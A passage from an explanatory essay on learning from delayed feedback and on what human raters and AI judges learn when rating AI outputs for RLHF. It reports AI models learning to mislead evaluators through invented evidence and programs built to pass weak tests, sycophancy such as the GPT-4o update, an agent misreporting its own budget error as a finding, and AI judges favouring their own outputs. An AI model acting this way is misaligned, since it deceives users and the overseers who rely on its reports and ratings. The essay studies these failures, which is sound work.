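The best split puts about 50% of people on improvement work and 33% and 17% on the other two tasks, which gives an output of 36.4. Suppose improvement work pays off only after a long delay, and the manager changes the split to 40%, 40% and 20%. Output first rises to 39.8, because the plant still benefits from past improvement work while more people are on the other tasks, and later drops to 35.6. If the manager then restores the best split, output falls to 32.5 before recovering to 36.4. A manager who expects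 every change to work at once will conclude that cutting improvement work helped and restoring it did harm.

The researchers gave this task to four learners. One repeated whatever had produced high output, and another tried small random changes and kept the ones that helped. A third looked for correlations between activities and output. The most sophisticated started with the form of the equation and estimated its exponents by regression. With no delay, the learners averaged between 94 and almost 100 percent of the best possible output. Picking a split at random and keeping it would have achieved 74.5 percent.

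All four learners did worse when the most important activity took effect late but they assumed it worked immediately. With long enough delays, they did worse than random choice. Many settled on a poor split, believing it was the best available, and stopped experimenting. Across 3,000 simulations with varied settings, each extra period by which learners misjudged the delay lowered the final result by 0.7 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the learner.

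The later version of the study, *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning* (Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman, 2009), reports that all four learners reliably found the best split when they knew the correct delay. The harm therefore came mainly from being wrong about the delay. But these learners could never question their assumption about timing, while a real manager might notice that output keeps changing long after each decision and start to suspect a delay.

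### Why skipping maintenance looks productive

Suppose a factory runs for 40 hours a week, spends 4 of them on maintenance, and makes 10 units an hour in the other 36, for a weekly output of 360. If it stops maintenance, it makes 400 units in the first week, but wear lowers hourly output by 0.2 units each week after that. Weekly output stays above 360 until week 6, and total output stays ahead until week 11. By then the machines make only 8 units an hour. The manager saw output rise when maintenance stopped, and would see that week's output fall further, from 320 to 288, if it restarted.

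In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) studied improvement programs in more than a dozen cases, in industries from cars to telecommunications. They found that firms often got stuck in a "capability trap". Managers under pressure told people to work harder, and people made time by cutting maintenance, training and improvement. Repenning and Sterman call the early weeks after these cuts, before the process deteriorated, a "grace period". Once it deteriorated, managers applied more pressure, and the cycle repeated.

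Managers misread the results partly because they can't see where the extra effort comes from. In Repenning and Sterman's example, each worker has to find six more productive hours a week. The worker gets two hours from shorter breaks and less web browsing, and takes the other four from improvement work. The manager sees output rise by six hours' worth and concludes that the staff had been slacking, overestimating the effect of pressure on effort by a factor of three. Workers hide the shortcuts because they fear missing their targets. If the manager later discovers the shortcuts, they look like proof that the staff can't be trusted.

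The same delay can make a good improvement program look like a failure. Output falls while people spend time on the program, so managers may abandon it before it produces results and try another. These case studies explain how managers came to hold such beliefs, but they can't show how often delay alone is to blame. *The Capability Trap* suggests that the trap also contributed to the fatal collapse of the I-35 bridge in Minneapolis and to failures in child welfare and health care, which is plausible but harder to establish.

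Experiments provide more direct evidence that delay favors quick returns. Rahmandad and Gary (2020), in *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, had people run a simulated service firm. Longer delays pushed both members of the public and experienced managers towards strategies with quick returns, even when others were better. The managers trusted their initial ideas more, so they did worse than the other participants when the simulation didn't work as they expected. *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, which used a similar simulation, reports that random noise hurt learning only when delays were short. Perhaps participants learned too little from long-delayed results for noise to make much difference.

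### When delay does little harm

Delay matters much less if the learner records each decision and later matches it to its outcome. Delayed feedback can even help people memorize facts. In a 2007 experiment by Butler, Karpicke and Roediger, people read passages and took a test, and they retained more when feedback came a day later than when it came immediately. Test feedback is attached to a question, so learners don't have to work out which answer it refers to.

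The firm in the hiring example could do something similar by keeping separate records for each year's hires and comparing people who started in the same year. At the end of year 3, it would see that 20 of its first 100 type A hires had failed, compared with 45 of its first 100 type B hires. If it pooled everyone instead, it would count 65 failures among 500 type B hires, or 13 percent, and B would still look better than A, because most of those 500 people have not yet reached the year in which type B tends to fail.

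Statisticians solve this with survival analysis, which uses recent hires only for the years they have completed. Of the 500 type B hires, 475 got through their first year. All 285 who have completed a second year got through it, as did 55 of the 95 who began a third. The estimated chance of lasting three years is

475/500 × 285/285 × 55/95 = 0.55,

which is correct.

Even with good records, a firm can make many bad hires while it waits for results. By the end of year 3, the firm has hired 400 more people of type B, which will lead to 100 more failures than hiring type A would have. Hiring equal numbers of each type would have halved the extra failures. A firm that hires four people a year would have only about two extra failures over the same period, so it has much less reason to hurry. Records also help less if the candidates change. If a university revises its courses, the results of earlier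 graduates may be a poor guide to how later ones will do.

### Early indicators and how they fail

A firm that can't wait three years needs something it can measure sooner, as does anyone who judges advice before its consequences are known, including people who approve an AI model's answers. The firm can check an early indicator against older cases for which it has both measurements. Even an indicator that predicts individual outcomes well can mislead. Among the first 200 people in the hiring example, success after one year correlates at 0.54 with success after three, but the one-year results rank the two types in the wrong order.

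The statistician Ross Prentice set out a stricter test for medical trials in 1989. Let S be the early indicator, Z the option chosen and Y the final outcome. The indicator must satisfy

P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S).

Once you know the indicator, also knowing which option someone received must not help you predict the outcome. First-year success is far from meeting this condition. Of the people who got through the first year, none of the 80 type A hires later failed, compared with 40 of the 95 type B hires.

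Doctors made the same mistake with heart attack survivors. Those with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress these beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this treatment on patients in whom the drugs had already suppressed the irregular beats. In results published in 1991, 63 of 755 patients who took either of two such drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 who took a placebo. The drugs improved the indicator but also affected survival in other ways.

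Combining several early measures can account for more of the ways an action affects the final outcome. In 2019, Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and colleagues used employment rates from the first year and a half of a job training experiment in California to closely estimate the program's effect on employment over nine years. They could check the estimate because the long-term results already existed, which is seldom true when a firm adopts a new way of hiring.

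An early indicator can also stop working once people have a reason to influence it. If a firm rewards managers for keeping new hires through the first year, the managers may give struggling employees easy work until the review is over. The firm can catch this only if it keeps following some hires to the final outcome after it starts relying on the early indicator.

A firm also has to decide which outcome to treat as final. If people who fail leave halfway through the year, 100 type A hires provide 250 years of work over three years, while 100 type B hires provide about 268. Type A's total overtakes type B's only in the fourth year, so a firm whose projects last three years might reasonably prefer type B.

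## What raters of AI outputs learn about their own judgment

People who compare answers from AI models usually don't learn whether they chose the better one, because they move on to the next comparison before anyone acts on an answer, and nobody tells them what happened. A firm does eventually learn whether its hires succeeded, even if it takes three years. Companies train models on raters' comparisons, so mistakes that raters never discover can affect how a model behaves.

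### How ratings train a model

A *rater* is a person who scores or compares AI outputs for training or evaluation. The usual way to train on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer gives a prompt to the model it wants to improve, called the *policy*, samples two answers and asks a rater which is better. After collecting thousands of comparisons, the developer trains a second model, the *reward model*, to predict raters' judgments. It then adjusts the policy towards answers that the reward model scores highly. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) analyzes the online version, in which the developer keeps collecting new comparisons as the policy changes.

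Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula that relates scores to paired comparisons. If r(x, A) is the score of answer A to prompt x, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))).

If answers A and B have equal scores, the formula gives a 50 percent chance that a rater will choose A. The chance is 73 percent if A scores 1 point higher and 88 percent if it scores 2 points higher. Training estimates the scores from raters' choices. If raters choose A over B in 80 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(80/20), or about 1.39. The gap would be the same whether both answers were excellent or both were dangerous, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores.

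The formula also assumes that raters pay attention. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the difference in scores by an effort term between 0 and 1. At an effort of 0.5, the 80 percent preference falls to 67 percent, and at zero it falls to 50 percent. The reward model receives only the choices, so it can't distinguish careless raters from outputs with similar scores.

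When adjusting the policy, the developer limits how far it moves from its starting point. In the standard version, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

old probability × e^(r/β),

where a larger β means a tighter limit. With β = 0.5, if two answers start out equally common and one leads by 1, it becomes about 7.4 times as common as the other.

Four learners therefore take part, and each gets different feedback.

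| Learner | Learns from | Usually gets no information about |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | Guidelines, test items, comparison with other raters | Whether an answer worked for the person who asked |
| Reward model | Raters' choices | Whether those choices were right |
| Policy | The reward model's scores | Whether a high score was deserved |
| Developer | Benchmarks, new ratings, user behavior | How the policy would have turned out with different ratings |

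A reward model is built to predict raters' judgments, so if raters share a mistake, a model that reproduces it is working as intended. The developer has other evidence, but that can mislead too. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a flaw in RewardBench, a once popular test of reward models. In its math problems, the better answers put the result in a box and the worse ones put it after a heading, so a reward model could pick the better answer by its formatting.

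### What companies tell raters

Wang and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA published their instructions to raters along with more than 40,000 rated pairs of answers. Two outside companies, Scale AI and Translated, managed the over 6,400 people who took part. Three to five raters judged each pair independently. Each rater chose one of six levels of preference or rejected both answers, and wrote a sentence or two of explanation.

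The instructions put overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. Raters should normally use length and complexity only to break ties. In one example, a user asks who won Euro 2024. An answer that names the right winner but the wrong date and city should rank above one that names the wrong winner and gets the other details right. Raters learn from a rubric like this how much each fault matters to the developer, but it won't help them notice a false statement they would otherwise miss.

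Some raters get much less explanation. A Guardian report on Google's contract raters, reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), describes a worker who chose whichever of two answers fitted the guidelines better and then rated it for violations. According to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, which covers the same report, many raters faced tight deadlines and rapidly changing guidelines, and one said raters had no idea how their work was used. These accounts come from only a few workers. But if the guidelines change every few weeks, what a rater has learned about the old ones may no longer apply.

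Raters can also learn habits that aren't in any written instructions. In the NVIDIA data, Scale AI's workers tended to give clear preferences, while Translated's workers tended to rate answers close to a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, perhaps unintentionally, to give stronger judgments. Translated's raters also worked on different prompts, which may have produced answers closer in quality.

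Raters get their most direct feedback from test items with known answers, which companies mix in with the ordinary work. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits because raters' standards drift over time. Liu and colleagues argue that good test items have nearly certain answers and look like the rest of the work. They suggest using a reward model to find pairs where one answer is clearly better. On most of the datasets they tried, the model matched human choices more than 90 percent of the time on the tenth of pairs where its confidence was highest.

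In an experiment with 90 raters, these hidden test items separated accurate raters from inaccurate ones better than obvious attention checks such as "Please select the first option". But the test items are clear-cut, so the learning setting covers only the easy part of the target setting, and test scores don't measure how well a rater handles difficult items. Suppose a rater is right on 90 percent of clear items and 60 percent of hard ones, and 70 percent of the real work is hard. The rater will score about 90 percent on the tests but be right on only 69 percent of the real work.

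Raters may also adjust their effort to the test. In the payment scheme that Liu and colleagues analyze, raters earn a bonus for passing, so they work just hard enough to be likely to pass. Adding test items therefore helps less than ordinary statistics would suggest. By the paper's formula, going from 25 items to 100 reduces the company's loss from being unable to observe effort by a factor of only about 2.4. Raters also learn little from a bonus, because it doesn't show which of their judgments were wrong.

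### When agreement rewards accuracy

When there is no known answer, companies often check whether raters agree. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had six people compare 120 pairs of answers. One person agreed with the other five less than those five agreed with each other (0.49 against 0.56), so the researchers excluded that person and used the other five as the standard for scoring AI models. The excluded person may have been careless, but someone who noticed errors the others missed could also have had a low agreement score.

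Suppose one rater is right with probability p, another is right with probability q, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

| | Rater who is right 60 percent of the time | Rater who is right 90 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Other raters are right 80 percent of the time | 56 percent agreement | 74 percent agreement |
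| Other raters are right 40 percent of the time | 48 percent agreement | 42 percent agreement |

Scoring raters by their agreement with other raters rewards accuracy as long as most raters are right. When an item misleads most raters, those who judge it correctly get lower scores. The textbook's list of common errors includes preferring longer answers because they look more helpful, and fluent answers even when they are wrong. If 80 percent of raters favor the longer answer, a rater paid for agreement has an incentive to choose it too, whatever its merits. Such a rater learns to predict other raters' choices, as the reward model does.

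Very high agreement can reveal nothing about the cases that matter. In *PairPref* (2026), one person accepted all 200 items in a check and another accepted 199. Researchers usually correct for chance with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If one rater accepts all 200 items and another accepts 199, they agree on 99.5 percent of the items, whichever one the second rater rejects. Given how often each rater accepts, chance alone would produce the same level of agreement, so κ is zero. Their agreement is no evidence that both can recognize a bad item.

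Developers also raise agreement by removing ratings. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that κ for helpfulness in NVIDIA's earlier dataset rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after NVIDIA kept only the three closest of up to five ratings and removed raters who often disagreed with others. The newer dataset, which also kept the three closest ratings and excluded items with large disagreements, reached 0.89. If five raters tossed coins to choose between two answers, at least three would always match, so keeping the closest three would give perfect agreement. NVIDIA's raters weren't choosing at random, and Wang and colleagues credit strict recruitment as well as filtering. But the 0.89 measures agreement only among the ratings kept after filtering, so it doesn't show how often two raters agree.

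Checking whether raters agree with themselves avoids penalizing an accurate minority. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up an opinion on the spot when asked to rate something. In their study, removing highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on whether an answer was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. This shows that choosing whose ratings to keep can determine what the reward model learns. Consistency doesn't prove accuracy, though, since a rater who always prefers the longer answer is perfectly consistent.

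Adding raters to each item reduces random error. If 60 percent of possible raters would prefer answer A, a single rater will choose B 40 percent of the time, while a majority of nine will choose it 27 percent of the time. But nine raters cost nine times as much per item. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) offers a method for managing this trade-off. If A is the wrong answer, though, adding raters makes the wrong verdict more likely.

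### How often raters agree

Agreement among raters varies widely with the kind of judgment. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people decided whether a response broke a specific rule, and in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people chose the more persuasive of two arguments. In OpenAI's GDPval, graders compared professional work by people and AI models, and the newsletter Justified Posteriors gives their rate of agreement.

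| Judgment | Agreement between two people |
|---|---|
| Whether a response broke a rule | 88.9 percent |
| Better research report | 71.4 percent |
| Better piece of professional work | About 70 percent |
| More persuasive argument | 56.0 percent |

Two people choosing between two answers at random would agree half the time. The experts who judged research reports agreed at a rate a little less than halfway between that and perfect agreement. They agreed more about law (κ = 0.50) than about the arts (κ = 0.35).

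The agreement figures don't show a clear trend over time. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) cites a finding that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80 percent of the time on chatbot answers, about as often as people agreed with each other. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports κ values of only 0.27 and 0.39 for two preference datasets. These studies differ in the tasks they used, how they treated ties and how much they filtered, so a higher figure doesn't necessarily mean better raters.

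### The rater and the admissions officer

A rater who compares two AI answers usually sees no outcome for either. Suppose a user asks how to stop a pipe leaking, and the rater prefers the answer that recommends tape to the one that recommends a new washer. The rater never learns whether the tape held. An admissions officer sees how accepted students turn out but not how rejected ones would have done, which is the selective labels problem. The officer can still calculate a hit rate, which the rater can't, although it may be a poor measure of the officer's judgment.

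Liu and colleagues explain that raters can't learn how good their judgment is from the finished model's performance, because developers train on a mixture of data from many people and other AI models and can't trace a good or bad result back to one rater. Even if they could, the result would arrive months after the judgment.

Most raters get no feedback on whether they chose the better answer. A rater who has compared 10,000 answers may feel experienced without having learned whether any of those choices were right. The feedback they do get can mislead them, because passing easy tests and agreeing with colleagues can both look like evidence of good judgment on hard questions.

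The rater is better off than the officer in one way, because both answers are fully visible. When one answer is better because it is clearer or follows the requested format, the rater can recognize that without seeing a later outcome. Missing outcomes matter when quality depends on something outside the text, such as whether a medical claim is true or a plan would work.

### Answers that nobody rates

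Raters can compare only the answers they see. If these all come from the policy, answers of a kind it rarely produces will get few ratings. Suppose the policy asks a clarifying question in 1 percent of its answers. In 1,000 comparisons of two answers each, about 20 of the 2,000 answers will include one. If hurried raters mark these answers down and the reward model scores them 1 point below the rest, the policy update with β = 0.5 will cut their share to about 0.14 percent. The next 1,000 comparisons will include about three of them. If their score stays the same, a second update will reduce that to fewer than one per 1,000 comparisons.

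The low score may have been a mistake, but the comparisons that could correct it have almost stopped, as in the hot stove effect.

NVIDIA gave raters a wider variety of answers by drawing its pairs from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, some of them very small. But a newer policy may write in ways that none of those models did. NVIDIA also told raters to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, so a reward model trained only on these ratings would have to extrapolate to some of the questions where bad advice does the most harm.

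Researchers who study exploration try to choose more informative comparisons. Li and Yan choose pairs of answers whose difference in score is uncertain and could change what the policy should do. Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 2.0, give or take 0.1, and B at 1.9, give or take 1. Comparing A with B is useful because B may well be better. If answer C scores −3, give or take 1, its score is as uncertain as B's, but comparing A with C is less useful because C has almost no chance of being the best.

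Li and Yan proved that, in a simplified setting with a fixed set of options, the total loss from imperfect choices during learning grows no faster than T^((β+1)/(β+2)), where T is the number of rounds and β again controls how closely the policy stays to its starting point. With β = 0.5, the limit on the average loss per round falls by about 60 percent for every tenfold increase in rounds.

Many methods for training AI on human feedback add a bonus for uncertain answers, but they can't estimate it reliably when past ratings cover few of the possible answers. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents a method that calculates the bonus directly from past comparisons.

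Exploration is easier here than in hiring. A firm that tries out doubtful candidates has to employ some who fail, whereas a developer that asks about a doubtful answer loses a few minutes of a rater's time. But exploration only adds ratings and doesn't show how the answers turn out in use. If raters can't tell that a rare answer is better, having them compare it a thousand times will only reinforce the reward model's wrong score.

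### Users who click approval

Developers can also collect ratings from the people who use their models. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes learning from users' choices between two answers shown side by side, with a built-in check on the quality of those choices. Users know what they wanted, and some will find out whether the advice worked, which a paid rater almost never does. But they often choose before trying either answer, and if they then follow only one, they never see the result of the other.

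Users who click an approval button are also self-selected. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are beginners and half are specialists, and 10 percent of the beginners but only 1 percent of the specialists click to rate an answer. Version X satisfies 90 percent of beginners and 30 percent of specialists, while Version Y satisfies 80 percent of each group.

| | All users satisfied | Approval among those who click |
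|---|---|---|
| Version X | 60 percent | 85 percent |
| Version Y | 80 percent | 80 percent |

The clicks favor the wrong version, and collecting more of them would not change that. The developer could correct for the difference if it knew which users were specialists and enough of them clicked. Otherwise, it could ask a random sample of users for ratings and try to get nearly everyone in the sample to respond.

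### Checks, experts and AI help

Some tasks don't need a rater's opinion. A computer can run a program or compare the answer to a math problem with the known solution, and developers can train directly on the result. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote and reviewed 936 studies over 12 weeks. Most of the studies' experiments were small enough to rerun, and the agents checked them reliably when they ran the code. Automatic checks make part of the environment much kinder, but they leave human raters with the tasks that are hardest to check, such as judging whether a story is engaging.

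Expert raters can help even without feedback on their ratings, because they have had feedback in their own field. A programmer who has seen code fail can recognize a similar fault in an AI model's answer. For NVIDIA's dataset, raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers. In December 2024, Android Authority covered concerns about Google contractors who had to judge Gemini's answers on subjects outside their expertise. They had previously been able to skip such questions.

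Expertise helps less when professionals rarely find out who was right. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts in emotional support agreed well about whether a response soothed the user (κ = 0.80) but much less about whether it endorsed the user's view (κ = 0.40, 95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64). In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts scored business advice, and the average correlation between pairs of experts was only 0.16.

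Experts also need time to check the work behind a report. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment run by GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. Astra gave the models it was testing too small a budget for their answers, so 22 percent of runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A rater who compared only the final reports might well have rewarded the surprising finding.

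AI assistance could help raters notice such errors. OpenAI reported in 2024 that code reviewers helped by a model trained to write critiques did better than unaided reviewers 60 percent of the time. NVIDIA's instructions encouraged raters to search the internet but banned AI tools, which keeps those tools from influencing the ratings. An assistant with the same weaknesses as the model being rated could make a rater more confident in a bad answer, so an assistant's value depends on whether it finds errors the rater can confirm.

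### AI models as raters

Developers increasingly use AI models to do the rating. These AI judges often agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA*, an AI judge agreed with human raters 86.7 percent of the time, while human raters agreed with each other 88.9 percent of the time. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared AI models and crowd workers with the human coders of 14 published studies. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, the AI models averaged 0.33 and the crowd workers 0.20.

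Comparing an AI judge's agreement with a group to the agreement between individuals can exaggerate the judge's advantage. In the study of business advice, the AI judge's scores correlated at 0.72 with the average of the 16 experts, while pairs of experts correlated at 0.16. But an average is easier to predict than one person's scores, because individual quirks cancel out. With pairwise correlations of 0.16, a typical expert would correlate at about 0.34 with the average of the other 15, so the AI judge still did better, but by a smaller margin. For the same reason, an AI judge can agree with the majority more often than two people agree with each other. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, people agreed with each other about persuasiveness 56 percent of the time, while an AI judge matched the majority 72 percent of the time.

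These results show that AI judges are good at predicting the consensus. When most people make the same mistake, an AI judge that agrees with them makes it too.

AI judges can also favor their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions. On average, they ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. All eight showed this bias, including those that wrote some of the weakest answers. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce the bias and could worsen it.

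*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) warns that many earlier tests confused bias with quality. A strong model that always prefers its own answers to a weak model's may be right. The medical study partly avoids this problem because it compares different judges' rankings of the same answer. Estimates of the effect's size also vary across studies. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two judges rated smaller models from their own family 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points higher than other judges did, while a third rated its own family 2.8 points lower.

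Detailed rubrics don't remove AI judges' bias toward their own outputs. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measures this bias with a ratio, where 1 means no self-preference. On coding tasks, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that the judges recognized as their own. Text in a judge's own style is more predictable to it, but this didn't fully explain the bias. Even among the most predictable outputs, the ratio was 1.48 for coding, though only 1.03 for health questions.

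In November 2026, Hong of the research group Epoch AI described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how six recent models performed on tasks drawn from the group's own research and operations. Epoch's staff graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. The staff may favor work that resembles their own, but they had a detailed standard to grade against. They also found that in research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on first attempts. A developer that used such a model to rate research could end up rewarding those habits.

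Taking a majority vote among judges from several model families, as the study of story feedback did, can reduce the effect of each judge's bias toward its own family. It doesn't help with errors that the families share, such as a bias toward long or confident answers. To find those, the developer still needs some cases where it knows which answer was better, including hard cases and cases on which the judges disagree.

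## How training on ratings changes what raters see

After each round of training, a model's answers contain more of whatever raters approved. An employer's interviews don't change next year's applicants in this way unless the applicants find out what the interviewers like. Training also changes the mistakes a model makes, so a developer that collects hard test cases with known answers has to keep replacing them.

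### More approval, same accuracy

Suppose raters approve 90 percent of correct answers, 10 percent of plainly wrong answers and 80 percent of wrong but persuasive answers. Suppose also that training leaves the share of correct answers unchanged but replaces most of the plain errors with persuasive ones.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 percent | 60 percent |
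| Plainly wrong answers | 30 percent | 5 percent |
| Persuasive wrong answers | 10 percent | 35 percent |
| Answers that raters approve | 65 percent | 82.5 percent |
| Approved answers that are correct | 83 percent | 65 percent |

Approval rises by 17.5 points although the model is no more accurate, and an approved answer is now more likely to be wrong. The raters' standards haven't changed, but the errors are harder to spot, so they approve 71 percent of wrong answers, up from about 28 percent before training. The model seems better to the raters because they now reject 17 or 18 answers in 100 instead of 35. Testing the raters on the old answers would show no decline in their judgment.

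Accuracy stays at 60 percent in this example because the model can't answer the other questions correctly, so training can change only how it gets them wrong. On those questions, training shifts the ratio of plain to persuasive errors from 3:1 to 1:7. The standard update, which multiplies an answer's old probability by e^(r/β), produces this shift if the score r is the approval rate and β is about 0.23.

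If the model could work out some of the missing answers, training would favor those answers, because raters approve correct answers slightly more often than persuasive wrong ones. If the mix became 80 percent correct, 5 percent plainly wrong and 15 percent persuasive but wrong, approval would be 84.5 percent. That is only 2 points higher than in the first case, although accuracy would be 20 points higher. A developer who sees approval climb from 65 percent to the low eighties can't tell which of the two cases has occurred.

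As with the self-fulfilling predictions in lending and policing, training on the reward model's predictions of approval makes approval rise. But approval doesn't make a wrong answer right, so the rise shows only that raters approve of more answers, not that more answers are correct.

### Errors that evaluators stopped catching

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training fools real people in this way, using small models that are now several generations old. Evaluators judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. In a reading task, 35 people hired through a freelance site saw a model's answer to a two-option question about a long passage, and its argument for that answer. They had three minutes to check the answer. In a programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program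 was correct, and could run their own tests on it. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and knew the right answers.

For the reading task, the researchers tried one reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments and another trained on general chatbot preferences. For the programming task, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because a pilot study had shown that the students mostly relied on a few simple tests.

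| | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9 and 58.5 percent | 41.0 and 65.1 percent |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8 and 48.2 percent | 46.7 and 70.2 percent |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3 and 45.7 percent | 29.6 and 47.9 percent |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three, and evaluators in the first row did worse than chance. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, so the evaluators weren't being lazy. After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence, and incorrect programs often passed every test a student wrote. Before training, incorrect programs typically failed the first test.

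Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original study's code and found serious faults. In the reading task, the reward models never saw the passage, so they could score an argument only by how it sounded. The policy saw only the opening, which in 86 to 88 percent of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model learned to answer with the same letter about 98 percent of the time. They then switched to a newer model, showed the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, and let the policy reason before answering. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent.

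Both results fit the worked example. A policy that can't see the evidence can't learn to answer correctly, but it can learn to sound convincing. The evaluators in the original study did accept more wrong answers, so the study still shows that training against an uninformed grader can make errors harder for people to catch, but it is weak evidence about how often ordinary training does this. Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the human study. Their model still got 28 percent of the questions wrong, and nobody has checked whether those errors are easier or harder for people to spot than the earlier ones.

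### Agreement as a route to approval

One way to be persuasive is to agree with the reader. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse or flatter users even when they are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training increases it. Suppose a user's question contains a false belief, and a share p of the policy's answers endorse it. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) among the answers that endorse the belief, m₀ the average among those that correct it, and Z the average among all answers. Training then changes the share of endorsing answers by

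p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z.

Endorsement becomes more common whenever m₁ is greater than m₀. If the policy almost never endorses the belief before training, p(1 − p) is close to zero and little changes. With light training (a large β), endorsement becomes more common if endorsements score higher than corrections on average. Heavier training puts more weight on the highest scores, so a few exceptionally high-scoring answers can reverse this result.

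Suppose half of the answers endorse the belief and half correct it. Every correction scores 1. Nine in ten endorsements score 0.5, but one in ten is charming enough to score 3, so endorsements average 0.75. Light training (β = 5) reduces endorsement slightly, from 50 to 49 percent, which would reassure a developer who tried it first. Stronger training (β = 0.5) raises endorsement to 85 percent.

Shapira and colleagues attribute the difference in scores to raters who favor answers that agree with the user. In their experiments, reward models often scored answers that agreed with the user higher than answers that corrected the user, and the gap between these scores predicted the direction in which the policy's behavior would change.

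### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

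OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good before the launch, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. It finished the rollout on April 25 and began a full rollback on April 28. Its first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

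This is the company's own early account, and it can't show how much of the problem came from the clicks because the update combined several changes. The trial with users was still a poor safeguard, because the developer had trained the model partly on users' immediate approval and then tested it by measuring the same thing. A model that had learned to win approval without being more helpful would pass.

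Other developers have had similar problems. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a live trial of models trained to earn "Love" reactions from users. Placing a moderate weight on these reactions in training increased them by 9.7 percent and a heavy weight by 28 percent, but the model trained with the heavy weight also began to end conversations unnecessarily.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots already in public use, suggests why that might earn approval. Users typically clicked thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, while saying thanks and good night. They also tended to skip rating an early clarifying question and rate the final answer instead, so a model of their clicks favored wordy answers over clarifying questions. The developers used the clicks only as an extra score for ranking candidate answers, not to train the policy directly.

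### How people rate flattering advice

Experiments can separate the appeal of flattery from the other changes in a product update. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The paper also reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one that challenged them.

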